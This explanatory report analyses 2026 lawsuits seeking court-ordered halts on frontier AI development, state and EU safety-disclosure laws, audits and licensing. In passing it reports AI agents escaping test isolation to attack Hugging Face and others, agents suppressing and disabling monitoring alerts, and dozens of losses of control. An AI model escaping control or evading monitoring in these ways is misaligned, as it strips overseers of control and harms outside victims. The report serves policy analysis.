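Four nonprofits made the broadest request on 12 November, in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco's Superior Court. The nonprofits are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

The nonprofits, too, rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice and lets courts stop it. A plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws, and the nonprofits argue that the companies are breaking California's public nuisance law. This route matters to them because California lets a private person sue directly over a public nuisance only if that person has suffered a special injury.

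Accounts differ on what the groups want the court to order. The Associated Press account in Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* describes a halt on developing or deploying new AI models. The groups' own announcement, in the Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, describes a freeze on "increasingly advanced AI models" that can escape human control. Developing a small new model that translates recipes would violate the first version of the order but probably not the second.

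Meta declined to comment when the groups filed, and the other companies did not immediately respond. At the start of December, three weeks after the filing, it was too early for a ruling on whether the case could go ahead.

### Standing in state courts

Hunt chose a federal court. The 2026 plaintiffs chose state courts, which do not have to follow the federal rules on standing.

Attorneys general are in the easiest position to ask a court for a halt. In the June complaint, the Florida Attorney General relies on a statutory power to enforce the trade practices act in the public interest, which does not require him to show a personal injury. The act lets him seek an injunction against anyone who has broken it or is likely to. Otake answered Hunt's point about Massachusetts by saying that a legislature had authorised that suit, and a legislature has authorised this one too.

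The nonprofits do need an injury. Since a 2004 ballot measure, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The groups claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's supreme court accepted this kind of loss in 2023, when it let a medical association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time countering one of Aetna's policies. Time spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count. A year later, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from medical groups opposed to abortion, in one of the decisions that Otake applied to Hunt.

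The companies can still dispute the facts. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to campaign about AI, so a judge may doubt that AI diverted it from other work. Public Citizen works on many other subjects, so it should find the loss easier to show. Moving the case to federal court would probably not help the companies, because a federal judge who finds that the plaintiffs lack standing normally has to send the case back to state court instead of dismissing it.

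A greater obstacle may be that California judges can decline to hear an unfair competition claim if the order would require them to decide complex economic policy, do an agency's work, or supervise a defendant when someone else could do it better. In 2007, a state appeals court refused on these grounds to enforce staffing levels in nursing homes, a far simpler task than overseeing AI training. The nonprofits can answer that the court would not be displacing a regulator, because no agency licenses frontier models. But the companies can point out that California's legislature considered these same developers and chose to make them disclose their safety practices instead of halting their work.

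### Is building a dangerous model a public nuisance?

Public nuisance law originally covered problems such as blocked roads and foul smoke. Over the past few decades, states and cities have tried to extend it to products, and courts have disagreed about how broadly it applies.

California's lead paint case is the plaintiffs' best precedent. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it would poison children. The companies had to pay to make homes built before 1951 safe, even though they had sold the paint decades earlier and no longer controlled it.

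Oklahoma's supreme court took the opposite view in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. It held that nuisance law does not cover the making, marketing and selling of a lawful product. The court reasoned that the company had no control over the pills once it had sold them, and that an injury from a product does not interfere with a right the public shares. The majority also feared that manufacturers would otherwise face almost unlimited liability.

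The latest large case favours the states. In August 2026 New Mexico won an order requiring Meta to pay $567 million to abate a public nuisance, on top of a $375 million jury penalty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. New Mexico had kept its case out of federal court, as Florida has now done with its own.

Some of the Oklahoma court's objections do not apply to frontier AI. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change it at any time, whereas Johnson & Johnson could not recall pills that people had already taken. The Oklahoma reasoning does not fit the escaped agents, because OpenAI had not sold them. An experiment that breaks into strangers' computers is more like smoke drifting from a factory, which makes Bonta's nuisance claim more conventional than the nonprofits'.

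When a factory's smoke is a nuisance, a court normally orders the owner to stop the smoke but leaves the owner free to design new factories. If the nuisance is that agents escape during tests, the natural remedy is better isolation. OpenAI now says that it runs frontier training without a live internet connection, so it can argue that it has already made that change. The lead paint ruling does not help the plaintiffs here, because it made companies pay to repair old damage and did not forbid them to develop anything.

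Consumer protection law raises the same difficulty. If OpenAI misled Floridians about ChatGPT's safety, a judge can order it to stop misleading them. Training a new model doesn't deceive customers, so Florida would have to persuade the judge that the training is itself an unfair practice. The attacks on Hugging Face and the Australian government are good evidence of carelessness, but neither victim is a Florida consumer.

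To win a halt, the nonprofits have to argue that the next model is itself the nuisance, because nobody can make it safe enough to build. American courts sometimes act before a disaster. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a hazardous-waste landfill, largely because of what experts feared it would do in future, although the state's environmental agency had licensed the site. The majority required that the harm be highly probable. One justice, who agreed with the result, argued that a lower probability should be enough when the threatened harm is very severe. The nonprofits need a court to adopt something like that justice's view.

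### Weighing a halt before trial

Because a trial could be years away, a preliminary injunction may matter more than the final judgment. Elon Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company shows how hard it is to get one. In federal court, a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win and would suffer irreparable injury in the meantime, and the judge must find that fairness and the public interest favour the order. According to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big*, the judge refused the injunction in March 2025 because a central legal issue was a "toss-up". She also objected that some of Musk's evidence was hearsay or came from media reports. Florida's motion, which cites many press reports, may meet the same objection.

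California's test is looser. Its judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer, and a strong showing on one factor can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Florida's usual test is similar to the federal one. Uthmeier argues that because the trade practices act expressly provides for injunctions, the state only has to show a substantial likelihood of winning. If the judge agrees, Florida will not need to prove that waiting for trial would do irreparable harm.

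The federal appeals judge Richard Posner put the weighing into a formula in 1986. A court should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × Hₚ > (1 − P) × H_d,

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hₚ the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and H_d the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Most judges do not calculate in this way, but the formula shows what the plaintiffs have to establish.

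Suppose that a halt until trial would cost a developer $10 billion, and that the danger is a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which the halt would prevent. Count the harm to the public as the plaintiff's. The order is then justified only if the chance of that catastrophe before trial is above the following levels:

| Plaintiff's chance of winning at trial | Chance of catastrophe needed |
|---|---|
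| 10% | 9% |
| 25% | 3% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 80% | 0.25% |

A plaintiff with a novel legal theory must show a much higher chance of catastrophe than one with a strong case. The required chance also rises if the order would prevent only part of the danger. If the catastrophe is equally likely to come from any of five developers and the order binds only one, the total chance across all five must be five times as high as if it bound all five. Counting what the public would lose by waiting for useful models would raise the required chance further.

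### The defendants' own warnings

No court has a reliable way to measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the plaintiffs quote the defendants, whose own statements courts generally admit as evidence against them. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the nonprofits cite Dario Amodei's suggestion in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of a disastrous outcome. They also cite Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, though even Hunt, who used the same line, thought Altman was probably joking.

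Florida can cite more recent statements. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that companies should not train models unless they can make an "extremely strong case" that humans will keep control of them. Paul Christiano, OpenAI's newest board member, has written of a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term", and does not think OpenAI is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. In the motion, Uthmeier says that the defendants have asked the government "to tie them to the mast", and he offers to impose that restraint.

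This is the plaintiffs' best argument. It shows that developers knew of the danger, and such knowledge was decisive in the lead paint ruling. It also makes it harder for a developer to call the risk speculative, as OpenAI did in Hunt. At least in the nonprofits' case, it weakens a developer's objection that a halt would harm it, since Altman, Amodei and Musk all said in October that they supported an industry-wide slowdown. In the two-firm example, an order binding both firms would leave each better off than if both had shipped early.

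However, the statements prove less than the plaintiffs need. Amodei gave odds for AI in general, not for the next version of Claude, and he specified no time period. Christiano's warning is much closer to what they need because it concerns OpenAI and the near term, but he gave no number, and a judge would want to know what he meant by "meaningful". If he meant a risk of a few per cent before trial, the table suggests that a plaintiff with a fair chance of winning could justify a halt. The executives can also say without contradiction that AI is dangerous and that stopping a few companies by court order would make it no safer.

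Relying on companies' candour would also discourage it. If warnings about a product become the main evidence for shutting it down, company lawyers will advise executives and researchers to stop giving them. The public would then know less about the danger.

### Writing the order

A judge convinced by all this would still have to write an order the companies could follow. Breaking an injunction is contempt of court, so its terms have to be clear. Florida's rules of procedure require a judge to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail.

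The plaintiffs' drafts are not yet precise enough. Taken literally, Florida's ban on developing any model without outside approval would cover a spam filter. The eight states would allow self-improving models if OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values, but there is no accepted test for this, so the condition may amount to a ban. AI already helps to write the code for its successors, and the order would have to specify how much of this counts as self-improvement. The nonprofits' phrase "increasingly advanced" needs a baseline and a way to measure progress from it.

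A judge could measure capability by the amount of computation used in training, and forbid any run larger than the developer's largest so far. The developer can calculate that amount in advance, and an outsider can check it. But developers also improve models with better methods and with further training after the main run, so a limit on large runs might gain as little time as forecasters expect from Anthropic's six-week delay. Test scores are a more direct measure of what the plaintiffs fear, but a developer learns them only after training the model. A judge could instead allow training and forbid any use of a model that scores above a set level, but that would not satisfy plaintiffs who worry about a model escaping during training.

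Hunt's version was easier to write because he asked for OpenAI to keep its own promises. This gave the judge a list of conditions that the company had already called sensible, some of which, such as a percentage of a budget, were easy to check. Such an order would be milder than a freeze and only as strict as the promises, and it would give every developer a reason to promise less.

Someone would have to monitor whether the company complied with the order. Few judges could tell whether an experiment violated it, but they can appoint experts. To settle its federal antitrust case, Microsoft accepted oversight until 2011 by a committee of three software specialists with access to its source code. Monitors at a frontier developer would need access to training plans and internal models, which are also what spies would most want to steal. Florida's proposal depends even more on outsiders because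 they would approve each model, so whoever chose them would largely determine how strict the order was.

An injunction binds the defendants, the people who work for them and those who knowingly help them break it. The orders that Florida and the eight states seek would therefore leave OpenAI's competitors free to continue. The order that the nonprofits seek would cover the five main American developers, but not foreign companies or a new company that hired away their staff. It could impose a halt that the five say they cannot safely agree on themselves, because obeying a court order is not a conspiracy under antitrust law. A settlement in which all five promised to stop would carry more antitrust risk.

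If a state court ordered OpenAI to halt development of new models, the order would in practice apply everywhere, because OpenAI cannot stop developing a model in one state alone. Florida's proposed limits on minors, by contrast, would apply only to minors in Florida. Nine state courts have suits requesting a halt, and OpenAI has to defeat the request in all of them.

The nonprofits might not be able to afford a preliminary injunction. In California, a private plaintiff who wins one must post security to cover the defendant's losses in case the order turns out to be wrong. Using the figures above, that could be $10 billion for each developer, which no advocacy group could raise. California exempts public authorities from this rule, and a Florida judge can excuse the state from posting security.

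The losing side could appeal in either state without waiting for the trial. Appeals are slow compared with AI development. The lead paint defendants lost at trial in January 2014 and waited until November 2017 for a decision on their appeal. An appeal over a preliminary injunction should be faster, but in California it can still take more than a year.

The order's effect would therefore depend largely on whether it stayed in force during the appeal. In California, an appeal normally suspends an order to do something new automatically, but an order to refrain from something normally continues unless a court suspends it. An order to install safeguards would therefore probably be suspended, while a freeze would probably continue, although the companies would argue that a freeze also requires something new because it halts work already under way. A freeze that stayed in force could outlast several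 generations of models before any appeals court decided whether the judge had been right to impose it.

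## Laws that require safety frameworks, incident reports and audits

Legislatures have mostly required AI developers to write down how they manage the risks of their models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois postpones its most demanding duties for another year. The three state laws share so much wording that a developer can largely prepare for all of them at once, and none of them requires a developer to prove that a model is safe. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, its term for foundation models, since August 2025.

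### Which companies must comply

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. The count includes later training, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, even if it never releases the model. New York and Illinois use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

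Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The threshold exempts small firms from those duties, but it would also exempt a start-up that had raised billions of dollars and had nothing to sell yet. That start-up would still have to report serious incidents and publish some basic facts about each model it released. But California and New York could not fine it under these laws for failing to do so, because their penalties for those failures apply only to large developers.

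In their 2025 proposal for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested covering such a company by basing the rules on annual spending on AI research and development, with a threshold of, for example, $1 billion. They doubted that the computing power used in training was a good guide to danger, since developers can also improve a model by other means. Much also depends on how a company tests its models, protects them from theft and uses them internally, which rules for individual models can miss. The state laws are a compromise, since whether they apply depends first on the size of the model and then on the size of the company.

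The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, has to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. The Act sets stricter safety duties for models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses such a risk.

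| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Strictest duties | Model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500m | Same | Same | Model above 10²⁵ operations |
| Incident report due within | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, under the code of practice |
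| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the code asks for outside evaluation of most models |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

### What a developer must publish

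A large developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerously capable, what it does if so, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company. These laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The definition therefore excludes cases such as a chatbot encouraging one user's suicide.

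California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which should make a vague framework easier to challenge.

When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outsiders took part. It can publish these on the day of release, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must explain the redactions where it can.

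SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and it did not forbid the change.

The duty to report on internal use is more unusual because it applies to models the public may never see. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state has to agree to it. The developer writes the summary, and SB 53 doesn't give California officials the power to inspect the underlying tests.

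European officials get more information from developers. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer writes a report on each of its riskiest models before release and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer publishes a summary only if one is needed to reduce the risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show another way that it complies with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

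### What it must report after an accident

The states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which all three define as any of the following:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and a person is injured or dies as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or dies as a result.
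- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Developers might not have had to report any of the 2026 break-ins under this definition. The break-ins caused no known deaths or injuries, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion, so only the clause about deception could apply. In OpenAI's case, a prosecutor could argue that the hacking test was not designed to provoke deception, but would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that the episode revealed a higher risk of catastrophe. Google's incidents, which began with a set-up mistake, probably fall outside the definition.

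A later discovery fits better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Officials would still have to decide whether the agents had used deception.

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours of the developer learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But none of these deadlines helps while the developer hasn't noticed the incident. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*,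 which opened the state's November suit against OpenAI, alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The European code sets a separate reporting deadline for each kind of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The Hugging Face attack fits the cybersecurity category much better than it fits anything in the American definition. It is less clear whether the EU's rules cover an unreleased experimental model.

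The public will not see individual reports to the American states, because all three laws exempt these reports from public records requests. Officials will publish anonymous totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of an escape could help someone repeat it. But customers will not be able to tell which developers had accidents, and the totals may not give insurers much of the loss data they lack.

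### Who checks

California relies heavily on developers' own employees to report problems. A developer may not punish employees who work on critical risks if they tell the attorney general about a substantial danger or a violation of the law. An employee who is punished for this can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

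New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. The office will register large developers, charge them for its costs and review their reports. It can also write rules, including new reporting requirements, without further legislation. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports there, has no comparable power.

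Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. The General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state.

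Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its procedures work as intended. That is an improvement on relying on the developer's word. But the developer chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year, so an auditor that wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient. The state is also entitled only to the redacted report, so officials will find it hard to tell a lenient audit from a thorough one.

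The EU's regulator, the AI Office, can demand documents and commission independent evaluations of a model, with access to its source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, take the model off the European market.

### Fines in proportion

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. It can also charge $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to register. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported from the company's securities filing. At that rate, it takes in $1 million in about eight minutes and $3 million in 23 minutes. New York originally set the maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the larger of those equals less than four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

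The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, or about 11 days of revenue if the company's size is steady. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, and 3% of that is about $2 billion. But the AI Act uses the previous financial year's turnover, which makes the maximum much smaller for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If it had earned that much in every quarter of 2025, the largest possible fine in 2026 would be about $168 million, or 22 hours of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

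Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by skipping a test promised in its framework and releasing a model a week earlier. A $1 million fine would not deter the developer, even if it were certain to pay. New York would have to prove 18 separate violations before its fines exceeded the gain. A $168 million fine would be enough if the developer thought it had at least a 30% chance of paying it.

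A developer that breaks a published safety promise can face lawsuits as well as fines. New York's RAISE Act does not let private parties sue over violations of the act, but it preserves their rights under other laws. Someone injured by a model could therefore use the developer's framework as evidence of what it considered reasonable care, and investors in a listed company could sue if false statements about safety had misled them. The risk of such lawsuits may worry a developer more than the fine does, and it also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep the framework's promises to a minimum.

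### Enforcement so far

Eleven months after SB 53 took effect, California had apparently not announced any penalties under it. The number of incidents developers have reported is not public either, because the first annual total is not due until 2027. Attorney General Rob Bonta was preparing for enforcement by November 2025, when Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

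In September 2026 his office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena. It was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The November complaint alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. SB 53 punishes almost exactly that if the policies are part of the published framework, but Bonta sued under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

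Bonta may have sued under older laws because they offer remedies that SB 53 does not. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up any profits from the practices he is challenging. SB 53 provides only for a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The older laws also let him sue over an attack that may not count as a critical safety incident. He may still use SB 53 indirectly, through the Unfair Competition Law.

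The investigation also showed how hard it is to get information from an unwilling developer. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The attorney general's office says nobody outside the company knows the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

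The EU has a stronger position in such a dispute. It can punish a developer simply for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, so officials do not have to prove first that the model was dangerous. Developers' duties started in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It does not appear to have fined a frontier developer in its first four months with these powers.

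### Audits by agreement

The White House accord of 29 September includes some of the same measures without a statute. The five developers and Nvidia have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before Illinois requires its first audits. The companies are also to form internal safety teams by that date, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters. The auditors are therefore due to start work about a month before the standards for what they should check are settled. A company that misses a deadline may face embarrassment and the president's displeasure, but the accord sets no fine.

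Two developers have given outsiders much more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. The company likened them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. However, METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot send them away.

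Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster.

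Even so, METR used its freedom to write that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A California official who receives only the developer's summary would have been unlikely to notice this.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR now assesses both companies, which makes them easier to compare but also suggests that few organisations can do this work. Illinois will need enough qualified auditors for every large developer by 2028.

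### Rules that companies write for themselves

Critics object that these laws mostly make companies follow rules they wrote themselves. A large developer breaks the state laws if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a misleading statement, or departs from its framework. Releasing a dangerous model does not violate them if the developer fully followed its own framework, even a weak one. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) argues that developers still largely decide for themselves how to test models, which results justify a release and what to disclose about incidents.

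The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act would have gone further by prohibiting a developer from releasing a model that the developer determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState. Because the developer would have made that judgement, it could have avoided the ban by not investigating the risk thoroughly. The version that takes effect in January has no such ban.

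The laws may reward low standards. A developer that promises ten tests and performs nine has violated its framework, while one that promises five and performs them all has complied and will pass its audit in Illinois. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards under its framework's clause about a rival's careless release, it would still be following the framework.

Publicity somewhat discourages companies from weakening their safety frameworks, because they have to explain the change publicly and critics can compare them with their rivals. But criticism of Anthropic for dropping its commitment to pause did not make the company restore it, so publicity alone seems to be a weak constraint when a promise becomes burdensome.

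The objection is weaker against the EU's AI Act. The Act itself requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can find a company's framework inadequate even if the company has followed it fully. It is unknown how demanding the Commission will be.

Supporters of the state laws can accept most of this criticism and reply that nobody yet knows enough to write better rules. To set a standard for isolating models during tests, a regulator would need to know how often isolation fails and why. By September 2026 the public knew of only a handful of failures, but OpenAI later admitted 80 or more losses of control to Bonta's office. A standard based on the publicly known failures would therefore have used a small and probably unrepresentative part of the evidence.

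Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal helps explain what such information should cover. If the danger comes partly from how a whole company operates, officials need to know about its security, its internal use of models and its unreleased research. They cannot learn enough about these from documents that accompany a product. The quarterly summaries of internal risks provide some of this information. Audits provide more, because an auditor can compare what a company wrote with what its staff did.

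This reply supports disclosure in general better than it supports the present definition of an incident. An investigation revealed OpenAI's 80 losses of control, and most of them would probably not have been reportable under SB 53. A law meant to inform later rules should also require reports of near misses, which aviation regulators collect, because waiting for deaths or a billion dollars of damage defeats much of the purpose. New York's new office has the power to add reporting requirements, so it could ask for more. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of an incident.

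Information also has to arrive in time for someone to use it. On 4 September, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the legislators behind the three state laws, asked the leading developers to negotiate a common framework for pacing their work, with outsiders to verify it. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but did not want the framework to replace legislation, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Such a pact would deal with the speed of development, which the three laws leave to each company. It would also expose the companies to antitrust claims, a risk that already discourages them from making one.

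## Licensing and approval before training or release

A licensing law would require a developer to get permission before releasing a model, whereas the disclosure laws let it release one once it has published the required documents, however worrying they are. The heads of two leading developers have asked for something like licensing. In 2023 Sam Altman called on Congress to create an agency that would license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any that failed safety tests.

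### From application to appeal

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a licensing process based on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. A developer planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would need approval before training it and again before releasing it.

To get permission to train, the developer describes the model's design, training data and security, and predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training. If the model is much more capable than predicted, the regulator can demand stronger security or pause the training. A developer that underestimates its model therefore risks an interruption, while one that overestimates it pays for security it doesn't need. During training, the developer and regulator agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer then runs the experiments,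 and the regulator observes some and repeats a sample. If the model passes, the regulator issues a certificate specifying how the developer may deploy it.

Computing power is a convenient trigger but an unreliable sign of danger. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it. A trigger based on capability could apply only after training. Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test resembles the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested.

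The regulator also needs a standard of proof. The FAA expects any system failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. A drug company usually has to show a statistically significant benefit in two trials. Anthropic would let an agency act against models that pose a "significant risk" of catastrophe, but gives no number.

Anthropic's proposal is looser than a full licence, because a developer could release a model without waiting for the agency's consent. The agency could step in if required reports were missing, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then fine the developer, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offers several ways to limit this power, such as requiring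 the agency to ask a court for each remedy or giving developers a fast appeal. Under OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

### Who has to prove what

Suppose the evidence suggests that a new model's chance of causing a catastrophe is between 0.1% and 5%, and the law tolerates 1%. A plaintiff seeking an injunction has to show that the risk is above 1% and cannot, so the release goes ahead. Under a licensing law, the developer has to show that the risk is below 1% and cannot do that either, so the release is blocked. With the same evidence, the outcome depends entirely on who has the burden of proof. This makes licensing a much bigger change for AI than for a technology whose risks are well understood.

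Licensing also gives developers a reason to investigate their models, whereas liability can discourage them from doing so. A developer that needs a licence cannot sell its model until it has run the required tests. The developer still has a reason to hide bad results, so the regulator has to choose some of the tests itself.

In his statement to the UN Security Council, Altman accepted a similar burden in principle. Florida's demand for third-party approval would impose one on OpenAI alone.

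### Two ways to be wrong

A licensor can approve a dangerous model or block a safe one, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose that developers submit 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Approving a dangerous model costs the public $100 billion on average, and blocking a safe one costs $2 billion in lost benefits. The regulator can choose among three tests:

| Test | Dangerous models approved | Safe models blocked | Total cost |
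|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4 | 4 | $408bn |
| Standard | 1 | 19 | $138bn |
| Strict | 0 | 60 | $120bn |

The right choice of test depends on what the blocked models would have been worth, which the regulator can only guess. The strict test is best if blocking a safe model costs little enough, even though most of the models it blocks are safe. If blocking a safe model costs $3 billion, the standard test is better, with a total cost of $157 billion compared with $180 billion for the strict test.

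Officials may choose a stricter test than is best for the public if people blame them only for disasters. In 1974 the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Alexander Schmidt, said he could find no case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count. People injured by an approved drug can often identify the cause, but those who die for lack of an unapproved one rarely know that it would have saved them.

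This imbalance can shift when the people waiting know what they are missing. In 1988, AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters, and the agency later sped up access to drugs for life-threatening diseases.

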